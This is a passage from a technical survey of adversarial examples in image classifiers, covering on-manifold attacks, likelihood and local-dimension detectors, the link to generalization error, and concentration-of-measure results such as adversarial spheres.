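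The projection experiment has the same weakness. On FONTS, with six tangent directions among 784, random noise would have a tangent share of 0.8%, and its distance to the manifold would be 99.6% of its length. With the 50-neighbour approximation on EMNIST, the figures are 6.4% and 96.8%. These figures assume that the manifold is roughly flat over the length of the perturbation, which is doubtful for a budget as large as 0.3. Stutz and colleagues compared regular adversarial examples with unaltered images and with on-manifold examples, but neither comparison can show whether an attack differs from random noise. Their attack also starts from a random point within the budget and stops as soon as the label changes, so part of each perturbation they measured was probably noise.

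A better test would add random noise of the same length to the same images, project both sets, and compare the tangent shares. With $k = 20$ and $d = 3{,}072$, a share near 0.65% for the attack would mean that it leaves the manifold no more steeply than noise does. A much smaller share would support the gradient argument, since the attack would move less along the tangent directions than noise does. A share of 6.5% would be ten times that of noise, but the attack would still be within 15 degrees of perpendicular to the manifold, and the difference would hardly show in a histogram of distances. The test requires a decent estimate of $k$, and Haldar and colleagues' range of estimates for CIFAR-10 puts the baseline anywhere from 0.3% to 1%.

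### Likelihood under a generative model

Before anyone had measured distances or angles, researchers looked for indirect signs that adversarial images lie where data are rare. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, provided the evidence that Stutz and colleagues singled out as the only experimental support at the time. They trained PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Multiplying the predictions gives a probability for a whole image, which they report as bits per dimension:

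$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}.$$

A higher value means a less likely image. The average for CIFAR-10 test images is 3.0.

Song and colleagues then attacked a classifier with four standard methods at a budget of 8/255, and all four made the images less likely under PixelCNN. They turned this into a test by ranking each image's probability among those of the training images. An image near the bottom of the ranking probably didn't come from the same distribution. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, and less well on two methods that look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

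The likelihood test detected random noise just as well as adversarial perturbations. Of 10,000 clean test images, 175 scored above 4.5 bits per dimension; after Song and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255, 9,874 did. Over 3,072 dimensions, a difference of 1.5 bits per dimension makes an image about $2^{4600}$ times less likely, so by this measure the noisy images are very far from the data. Yet the classifier labelled 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean images. An iterative attack with the same 8/255 limit reduced its accuracy to zero.

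Leaving the likely region therefore isn't enough to fool this classifier. Song and colleagues accept this but argue that its tolerance of noise is a lucky by-product of its design, not something the data guarantee. They describe a modified classifier that gives a random label to any image above 4.5 bits per dimension. Its test accuracy would be 90.6%, almost as good as the original's, but it would label only about 11% of noisy images correctly. Like the two line segments in the plane, this example shows how little test accuracy constrains a classifier's behavior away from the data. It doesn't explain why trained networks tolerate most departures from the data but fail badly on a few.

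### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried a different indirect measure. Around a point on a flat sheet of data, doubling the radius of a small circle quadruples the number of data points inside it. In a solid block the number grows eightfold. The growth rate therefore gives a local estimate of dimension, which Ma and colleagues compute from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to a point's $n$ nearest neighbours:

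$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_n(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

They reasoned that a normal image lies on a low-dimensional manifold, while an attacker can change every pixel, so an adversarial image should have a higher local dimension. Their estimates of local dimension were indeed higher for adversarial images. They then used these estimates in a detector to separate adversarial CIFAR-10 images from normal and noisy ones. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the detector scored 98.9% against the strongest attack tested and 82.4% against a one-step attack.

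Unlike PixelCNN's likelihood, this measure does distinguish attacks from noise: noisy images scored about the same as normal ones. For that very reason it can't be measuring departure from the image manifold, since the noise departs from it too. Ma and colleagues took their distances between the network's internal activations, layer by layer, and not between images. In their CIFAR-10 network, the signal appeared only in the late, fully connected layers and was clearest in the final output. A simpler reading is that an attacked image ends up, inside the network, among examples from more than one class, and a mixed neighbourhood like that yields a higher estimate. (Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, took the raised estimates as a sign that the data manifold itself folds close to other classes there.)

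Later attacks showed that adversarial examples needn't have either signature. Ma and colleagues had tried to evade their own detector by penalising high local dimension during the attack, and failed on at least 95.7% of images in each dataset. Within weeks, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% against the same detector, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018). They also cut it to 9% against PixelDefend, which moves each image towards higher likelihood before classifying it. Some images evidently remain misclassified after a procedure meant to return them to the data distribution.

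Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that the local-dimension signal faded when they raised the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes an image. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of Carlini–Wagner examples at the lowest setting but only 43% at a middle one, even though they trained it each time on the same attack and setting they tested it on. This fits the mixed-neighbourhood reading. An example just past the boundary has neighbours from both classes, while one pushed deep into the wrong class should have neighbours mostly from that class. If the signal reflected distance from the image manifold, detection should have improved, because higher confidence usually takes a larger perturbation.

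Lu and colleagues also tested examples built against a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was as low as 1%, but the target network classified 96% of those images correctly, so there was little to detect. The MNIST results are more informative because, at the highest confidence setting, the target network misclassified at least 94% of the transferred images, and the detector flagged only about a third of them.

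*GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) estimated the dimension of a set of gradients, taken with respect to the network's parameters instead of the image, and found it lower for adversarial inputs than for natural ones. Ma and colleagues' result pointed the other way, but the two don't contradict each other because they measure dimension in different spaces. Neither study measures distance from the image manifold. GradID reports detecting between 92.7% and 100% of attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly without testing attackers who try to evade the method. Its algorithm also computes each gradient using the input's true label. A deployed detector wouldn't have that label, and anyone who did could spot a misclassified image by comparing the label with the classifier's output.

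## Are on-manifold adversarial examples just generalization errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors and that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same as generalization. Experiments support a close link between on-manifold robustness and generalization, but they are different quantities, and a classifier can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

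### The argument and its first test

The argument of Stutz and colleagues is short. On-manifold adversarial examples have non-zero probability under the data distribution, so they are generalization errors.

A single on-manifold adversarial example adds nothing to the generalization error, because under a continuous distribution any single image has probability zero. But if the example lies well inside a region that the classifier gets wrong, its close neighbours on the manifold are misclassified too, and together they have some positive probability $m$. A test set needs about $1/m$ images before it is likely to contain one of them. If $m$ is one in a billion, a test set of 10,000 images has about one chance in 100,000 of revealing the problem, while a gradient search may find it in 40 steps. A large enough test set would therefore expose such a mistake, but how much the mistake adds to the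 test error depends on $m$.

Stutz and colleagues tested the link by varying the amount of training data. They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, averaging results over five networks for each training set size. They then compared test error with the success rate of the latent-space attack on 2,500 test images. The success rate counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, because otherwise a network with more test errors would automatically seem more vulnerable.

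On FONTS and EMNIST, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together as the training sets grew, and the two were clearly related. The success rate of regular attacks showed no such relationship with test error. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to their generative models, which didn't produce images of clothing close enough to the real images that the networks misclassified.

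The trend also appeared with other network designs and other attacks, but the success rates varied widely. Stutz, Hein and Schiele's *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* plots results for two attacks that measure changes to the latent code in the L2 norm. On EMNIST, where test errors were at most a few percent, the L2 version of PGD fooled the networks on roughly 0 to 3% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises large changes without forbidding them, succeeded on roughly 50 to 60%. Predicting how often an on-manifold attack will succeed therefore requires knowing the attack as well as the network's test error.

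The trend is also broader than the argument implies, because it held even when many of the attacked images weren't on-manifold adversarial examples. Most of the attacked CelebA faces were unrealistic, and attacks that used a single generator for all classes sometimes turned one digit or letter into another. More training data may simply make a network better at handling many kinds of large, visible change, including some that never occur in real data.

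Work on predicting generalization provides some independent support. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that input margins, the distances from images to the decision boundary, generally didn't predict how well a network would do on new data, but they did when measured along directions in which the data vary a lot. These directions roughly approximate the manifold's tangent directions, so the finding is consistent with the idea that larger margins along the manifold go with lower test error.

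### Training on on-manifold mistakes

If on-manifold mistakes are test errors, then finding and correcting them during training should improve accuracy on new data. On-manifold adversarial training puts the latent-space attack inside the training loop:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big).$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights and $z_n$ for the latent code of the $n$th training image. In their experiments, Stutz and colleagues altered half of the images in training this way and left the other half unchanged.

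On FONTS, with the exact generator, this reduced test error substantially, especially with few training images. A small training set shows each letter at only a few angles and sizes, and the search adds ones that the network still misclassifies. Random changes to the latent code didn't have the same effect, presumably because most of them produce images that the network already classifies correctly, so it learns little from them.

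The benefit depends on the generator. A learned generator preserved most of the gain on FONTS, and the gain was still significant on EMNIST, but it shrank on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. A poor generator produces images that don't occur in the data. Training on them corrects mistakes that the network would never have made on a real test set and leaves many of its real mistakes uncorrected.

Stutz and colleagues recovered the accuracy gain without a better generator. They replaced the decoder with the shifts, shears, scalings and rotations used to build FONTS, and searched for the combination that most increased the network's loss. On FONTS, training on the resulting images is the same as on-manifold training. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these transformations cover only some of the ways in which real images vary, but they still produce realistic images, such as a slightly rotated shoe. Training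 on them improved accuracy more than training on random transformations did.

Detecting AI-generated images is an unusually favourable case because every image the generator produces is AI-generated, so altering its starting noise can't change the label. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trained a detector on images made by altering the starting noise of a diffusion model. The detector's average score in generalization tests rose from 79.19 to 94.63. Training on pixel-space attacks also helped, but much less.

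Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, tested on-manifold adversarial training on photographs. They trained StyleGAN, a generative model, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, then replaced each photograph with the closest image StyleGAN could generate. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, therefore lies exactly on the generator's manifold. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 74.72%. On-manifold adversarial training raised it to 80.77% when training used a one-step attack and to 78.10% when it used a five-step attack.

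The improvement carried over to the original test photographs, which StyleGAN can't reproduce exactly. Training with the one-step attack raised accuracy on them from 67.21% to 79.15%, and training with the five-step attack raised it to 73.88%. Part of this gain may have come from the networks becoming less sensitive to the difference between photographs and StyleGAN's copies, since all of them had trained only on the copies. Adversarial training in pixel space also raised accuracy on the photographs, but by less, and it slightly lowered accuracy on the copies.

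### Squiggles

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) introduces Squiggles, a family of datasets with an exactly known manifold and a known true label for every altered image. Each image shows one curve on a 60 by 60 pixel grid, and the task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself.

In the main version, SineNet, the latent code contains 1,200 random numbers. They set the heights, frequencies and phases of 300 waves, which add up to a path through the plane:

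$$\Theta(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{300} (a_i, b_i)\,\sin(\omega_i t + \phi_i).$$

A program picks 100 points along this path, scales them to fit the frame and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point. To find the label, it joins the points with straight lines and checks whether any lines cross. Every step from the code to the image is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to search the latent code directly, then compute the correct label of the resulting curve. The code is long, but the image depends only on 100 points with two coordinates each, so the intrinsic dimension is at most 200, compared with an ambient dimension of 3,600.

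Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66 million curves without repeating any, about 55 times the size of the ImageNet training set. The network correctly classified 98.75% of new curves and 98.72% of curves from a second generator that uses polynomials instead of waves. The task needs a lot of data, because accuracy was only 89.35% with about 33,000 training images and 97.95% with about 2 million.

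They then attacked the network in latent space with PGD, using nine L2 budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8. After each attack they recomputed the label and counted a mistake only if the network disagreed with the new label. Accuracy was lowest at a budget of 0.075, where it was still 94.8%. A pixel attack with an L2 budget of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. The latent and pixel budgets are in different units, but the contrast doesn't depend on matching them because none of the nine latent budgets reduced accuracy below 94.8%.

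The 94.8% figure probably overstates the network's on-manifold robustness. Accuracy rose again at larger budgets, which couldn't happen with a perfect attack, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. PGD pushed the curves towards the opposite answer, and with a large budget it often changed the true label as well. When the network's answer changed too, the result counted as correct. A search that stopped before changing the true label might have found more mistakes.

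### How close are the mistakes to the true boundary?

Because the label of any curve can be computed, Kindermans and Staats could also estimate how difficult each image was. They searched for the smallest change to the latent code that altered the true label, which gives an upper bound on the distance to the true class boundary. They guided this search with a network trained on the polynomial curves, so that it wouldn't share the errors of the network under study.

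About 6% of ordinary curves lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. Many of these had a crossing that was hard to see, such as a tiny loop. The other kinds of mistake compare as follows:

- Mistakes from the latent attack were closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, but farther away than test errors. Many looked ambiguous.
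- Mistakes from the pixel attack were spread out much like ordinary curves. The attack worked on almost any image, including curves with a large and obvious crossing.

Comparing the mistakes themselves gives better evidence for the claim of Stutz and colleagues than a correlation between two rates. The on-manifold mistakes resemble test errors in where they occur and how they look. Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable because a person might make them too. They also found a few mistakes far from the boundary that were harder to excuse.

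To test whether the pixel attack succeeded because it left the manifold, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on curves with random noise of standard deviation 0.08 added to every pixel. Accuracy under the pixel attack at 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining mistakes lay about as close to the true boundary as test errors did. They describe the noise as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that the attacked images lie inside it.

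That description is a little misleading. In 3,600 dimensions, this noise has a length of about 4.8 and hardly varies, so nearly all the noisy training images lie between 4.6 and 5.0 from the clean curve. Hardly any lie as close as 0.15, so the network must have learned to give the same answer throughout the space between, where it had few training images. The experiment does support the idea that ordinary training doesn't settle how a network behaves off the manifold, and that training there can. But PGD still did far more damage than random noise of the same length, and most of its remaining effect came from the off-manifold part of the change.

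Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels widened the gap between robustness to latent attacks and robustness to pixel attacks. Test accuracy rose to 99.59% and accuracy under the strongest latent attack rose to 98.62%, but the model became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training helped again, giving 96.50% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.15. But with four times as many pixels, the budget must double to allow the same change per pixel. At 0.30, accuracy was 88.52%, lower than the 92.84% at the smaller size. Kindermans and Staats don't expect noise training to keep working as images get larger, because the space around the manifold grows so fast.

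### Must the classes be separate?

Kindermans and Staats object that Stutz and colleagues put each class on its own disconnected manifold, although a 1 and a 7 can be indistinguishable even in MNIST. With a separate generator for each class, the latent space contains no border between classes, so nobody can measure how close a mistake is to the border or tell a blatant mistake from an excusable one.

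The objection applies more to the experiments of Stutz and colleagues than to their definition. The definition uses the most probable label, so it works even where classes overlap. But their attack can count a classifier's correct answer of "1" as a success when the generator for 7s produces an image that is more likely to be a 1.

Overlap also changes what perfect generalization would mean. If the same scrawl is sometimes a 1 and sometimes a 7, every classifier will get some of those scrawls wrong, and more training data won't help. These errors count toward the test error, but they aren't on-manifold adversarial examples when the classifier picks the more probable label. This problem doesn't arise in Squiggles, because geometry determines the label of every curve. The two classes still meet at curves that only just touch themselves, and most of the test errors occur around those curves.

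### An average and a worst case

Even if every on-manifold adversarial example is a test error, it doesn't follow that on-manifold robustness is generalization. Zhang and colleagues define the two risks separately. With $M$ for the data manifold and $\epsilon$ for the budget, they are

$$R_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \neq y\big],$$

$$R_{\mathrm{in}}(f,\epsilon) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \in M \text{ with } \|x'-x\| \le \epsilon \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big].$$

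The standard risk, which test error estimates, is the probability that the model misclassifies a randomly drawn input. The in-manifold risk is the probability that an attacker can cause a mistake by moving a randomly drawn input a limited distance along the manifold. It is at least as large as the standard risk, since the attacker may leave the input unchanged. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the gap between an adversarial risk and the standard risk the boundary risk. Stutz and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate against test error. Apart from a change of scale, that success rate estimates this gap, because it excludes images that the network already misclassified.

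How wide the gap is depends on how the mistakes are arranged. Suppose all the data lie evenly along a segment of length 1, all in one class, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of it. If those mistakes form a single block in the middle and the budget is 0.01, an attacker can reach the block from 3% of the segment. Now cut the block into 100 equal pieces and space them evenly. The test error is still 1%, but every point is within 0.005 of a mistake, and the in-manifold risk is 100%. (In many dimensions, even a single block of mistakes can be close to most inputs.)

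In an ideal case, minimising standard risk does not conflict with minimising adversarial risk. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) count a change to an input as adversarial only if it keeps the true label, as judged by a reference classifier such as human vision. They assume that this reference is Bayes optimal, meaning that it always picks the most probable label. They then prove that minimising any weighted sum of the two risks gives a Bayes optimal classifier, provided that training can choose from all possible classifiers. They add that ordinary training is enough to make a classifier robust if the optimal decision rule is unique.

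Uniqueness here means agreement everywhere except on a set of probability zero, so Tanay and Griffin's classifier that errs only on rational numbers would count as optimal, though it is far from robust. Ruling out such cases requires an extra condition, such as that mistakes occur in patches rather than at isolated points. The result also implies little about off-manifold robustness, because the data don't determine the decision rule there. Suggala and colleagues themselves argue that adversarial training is still necessary in practice.

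Real networks have some test error, and the gap can be small or enormous:

| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles (60 by 60) | Ordinary | 98.75% | 94.8% |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | On-manifold adversarial | 98.63% | 96.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.80% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | On-manifold adversarial | 78.93% | 26.66% |
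| On-Manifold ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.26% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | On-manifold adversarial, one step | 80.77% | 20.19% |
| On-Manifold ImageNet | On-manifold adversarial, five steps | 78.10% | 27.53% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from Xiao and colleagues, and the On-Manifold ImageNet figures from Lin and colleagues. (Xiao and colleagues also report results for ImageNet, but nearly all of those numbers are identical to Lin and colleagues' and shouldn't count as a second experiment.)

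Even on Squiggles, where the link looks closest, the latent attack roughly quadruples the error, from 1.25% to 5.2%. On the other datasets, two networks can rank differently on test accuracy and robustness to the latent attack. Of the two adversarially trained networks on On-Manifold ImageNet, the one with the better test accuracy is less robust to the latent attack. On CIFAR-10, on-manifold training made the network more robust but lowered its test accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. So test error doesn't determine on-manifold robustness, at least as these attacks measure it.

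The measurements also have weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the generator produces blurred images, and training on them could easily reduce accuracy on sharp ones. On-Manifold ImageNet has an exact manifold, but a single generator produces all ten classes and nobody recomputed the labels after the attack, so some apparent mistakes may be correct answers.

The results for the two MNIST networks are the hardest to reconcile with the view that on-manifold robustness is generalization. On-manifold training removed nearly all the mistakes that the latent attack could find, yet test accuracy fell by 0.19 percentage points. The mistakes may have been on the manifold but occupied so little of it that they hardly affected test error. Or the generator's images may differ from real digits, so the network learned to handle images that no test set contains. We can't tell these explanations apart on MNIST because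 its true manifold is unknown. We could on Squiggles, where on-manifold training would use only genuine curves with correct labels, so any mistakes it removed would be real mistakes on the manifold.

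## How can a tiny test error put almost every input close to a mistake?

On a line segment, a single small block of mistakes is close to only a small share of the data, but in hundreds of dimensions, a solid block of mistakes containing 1% of the probability can be close to nearly every input.

Let the error set $E$ be all the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Test error estimates the probability of $E$, while robustness depends on the probability of its neighbourhood $E^\epsilon$, which contains every input within distance $\epsilon$ of $E$. In high dimensions, the neighbourhood can have a much higher probability than $E$ because of concentration of measure. Under many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies within a short distance of any set that holds at least half of it.

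### A half-space in a Gaussian cloud

Suppose inputs have 500 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the coordinates add up to about 500, so a typical input lies about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$ from the origin. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate exceeds 2.33. The error region is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and an input has a 1% chance of falling in it.

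Half of all inputs have a positive first coordinate, and each of them is within 2.33 of the error set. That distance is about a tenth of an input's typical length. The share of inputs within a given distance of the error set rises quickly, from 9% at a distance of 1 to 37% at 2, 75% at 3 and 95% at 4.

None of these distances depends on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input grows with it. In three dimensions that length is about 1.7, so a move of 2.33 would be longer than a typical input. Random noise of a given length also becomes less dangerous as dimensions are added. In 500 dimensions, a random step of length 2.33 typically changes the first coordinate by only about 0.1, while an attacker can change that coordinate by the full 2.33.

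A differently shaped error set wouldn't help. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that among all sets with the same probability, a half-space has the smallest neighbourhood:

$$P(E^\epsilon) \ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P(E)) + \epsilon\big).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If the classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Reducing the error rate ten thousandfold, to one input in a million, only about doubles this bound, to 4.75.

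### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

In a study first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and is drawn uniformly from that sphere's surface.

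A network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere. The search for mistakes then used a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each step. This keeps the point on its sphere, so its true label can't change and any mistake is an on-manifold adversarial example.

The search found mistakes close to typical points. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest mistake found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. But 0.18 looks less small compared with the gap between the classes. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so even a perfect boundary halfway between them is only 0.15 from every data point.

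The off-manifold account can't explain these mistakes. At every point, each sphere has 499 tangent directions and one normal direction, so the codimension is 1, and the attack didn't use the normal direction. The results did depend on the number of dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100, the search eventually found no mistakes, and at 100 the average distance to a mistake settled at about 0.7.

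Their theorem is the spherical counterpart of the Gaussian inequality. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ of at least one half on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

In 500 dimensions, this limit on the average distance is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, 0.21 for one in a million and 0.23 for one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training set sizes, and took measurements throughout training. Whenever the error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance was close to the largest that any classifier with that error rate could achieve. An eight-layer network with 29 million parameters did about as well as a much simpler one.

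The simpler design shows how a classifier can be almost perfect on random points and still badly wrong. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The classifier is perfect if every $\alpha_i$ is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million random ones, yet most of its coefficients were outside that range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and the average was fine. An attacker can shift the point's length towards the axes with bad coefficients.

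The same design learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data, so the spheres don't make adversarial examples unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a method that needs only a modest amount of data. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. The method links every pair of points closer than a threshold just above 1.41, which connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A small change to a new point doesn't alter that pattern.

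However, ordinary training doesn't reliably preserve a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started the simple network with every coefficient in range and then trained it. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

### Smooth generators

A generative model may turn evenly spread latent codes into images, even though the images themselves don't lie evenly on spheres. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* that each image is $g(z)$, where $z$ contains $m$ independent standard normal numbers and $g$ is smooth. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most $L$ times that distance.

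A classifier of images also divides up the latent space, since every code leads to an image with some predicted label. The Gaussian inequality implies that most codes are close to a code with a different label, and smoothness then keeps the corresponding images close together. If no label covers more than half the data, the result is

$$P\big(r_{\mathrm{in}}(x) \le \eta\big) \ \ge\ 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)},$$

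where $r_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest image on the generator's manifold with a different predicted label. At $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83. Suppose $L$ is 1 and images are as long as their codes. With 100 latent numbers, a change of 2 is then a fifth of a typical image's length, and with 10,000 it is a fiftieth.

This theorem concerns changes of prediction, and it applies even to a perfect classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) separates such results from those about reaching a misclassified input, which require the classifier to make some mistakes. When a perfect classifier changes its answer along the manifold, the true class has changed too, so the new image isn't an on-manifold adversarial example as Stutz and colleagues define it. To bound the distance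 to a mistake, we can apply the Gaussian inequality to the codes of misclassified images instead. With a test error of 1%, at least half of all images are within $2.33L$ of a misclassified image on the manifold, though that image may belong to another class.

Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if small changes can't fool people, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables. One way to avoid this limit is to use a separate generator for each class, as Stutz and colleagues did, because switching generators changes the image abruptly.

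They compared their limit with real classifiers, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10 that takes 100 latent numbers as input. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the images have a point with a different predicted label, as a percentage of a typical image's length.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Test error | Along the manifold | In any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | – | 10% | 10% |
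| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The measured distances along the manifold are 12 to 21 times smaller than the limit. Some of that gap may come from a loose estimate of the generator's smoothness, but the theorem doesn't explain how fragile these networks are.

It explains the last column even less well. Fawzi and colleagues prove that any classifier can be modified so that its robustness in all directions is at least half its robustness along the manifold. The modified classifier finds the manifold point nearest to an input and returns the original classifier's answer there. If an attacker moves an image by $r$, the nearest manifold point is at most $r$ from the altured image, and therefore at most $2r$ from the original. The ordinary Wide ResNet's robustness in all directions is only about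 a thirtieth of its robustness along the manifold, far below the half that this modification guarantees. However, the modification requires finding the nearest manifold point exactly.

### Errors under random noise

Nobody knows whether real photographs are spread out enough for these theorems to apply. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoid the problem by adding the spread themselves. They make noisy copies of one photograph by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, then measure how often the classifier gets the copies wrong.

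If the boundary near the photograph is flat and the error rate under noise is $\mu$, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest mistake is

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. Noise of that strength has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, so an occasional mistake under heavy noise implies a mistake more than 20 times closer to the image than the typical noisy copy.

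Real boundaries aren't flat, but for most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PGD found the nearest mistake at about the distance the formula predicted. For individual images, the prediction can be further off. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.08$ were labelled "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest poodle mistake was 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

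The formula is a proven upper limit on the median distance from the noisy copies to a mistake, whatever the shape of the boundary, but it is only an empirical pattern for the clean photograph at the centre. Ford and colleagues found that the networks they tested were close to the proven limit. One of these had been trained adversarially, and it was more robust mainly because it made fewer mistakes under noise.

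This finding connects regular adversarial examples to a kind of test error, but on noisy images, which lie off the data manifold. These errors are also hard to reduce. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

The randomness can also come from the network. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, fixes an input and chooses the network's weights at random. For several types of convolutional network, there is then almost always a small change to the input that reverses the sign of the output. The result doesn't require the data to be spread out, but it applies only to untrained networks.

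### Data that aren't spread out

Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem doesn't carry over to MNIST. Handwritten digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the average distance to an error depends on where the errors are as well as how common they are. They constructed two imaginary error sets, both half-spaces. The first cuts across the direction in which the digits vary most and contains 1% of them, and the average distance to it is 6.59. The second cuts across a direction with little variation. It contains only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average distance to it is 0.084, nearly eighty times smaller.

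Real classifiers fall between these extremes. The average distance to the nearest mistake was 1.3 for an ordinary network with 0.7% test error and about 5.0 for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had 1.4% test error. (The true distances may be smaller, since a search can miss the nearest mistake.) These results rule out any theorem that a 1% error rate on MNIST forces mistakes to be as close as they are for ordinary networks.

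Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, state how spread out the data must be. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest probability density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where 1 is the density of data spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier assigns that class's label to no more than half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of a differently labelled point, with probability at least

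$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The exponent follows their proof because the published theorem has a misprint, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected.) If two classes each fill half the cube evenly, $U$ is 2. The probability is then at least 98.6% at $\epsilon = 1$, a small distance compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55.4 for CIFAR-10. The guarantee is much weaker for changes measured in the L-infinity norm.

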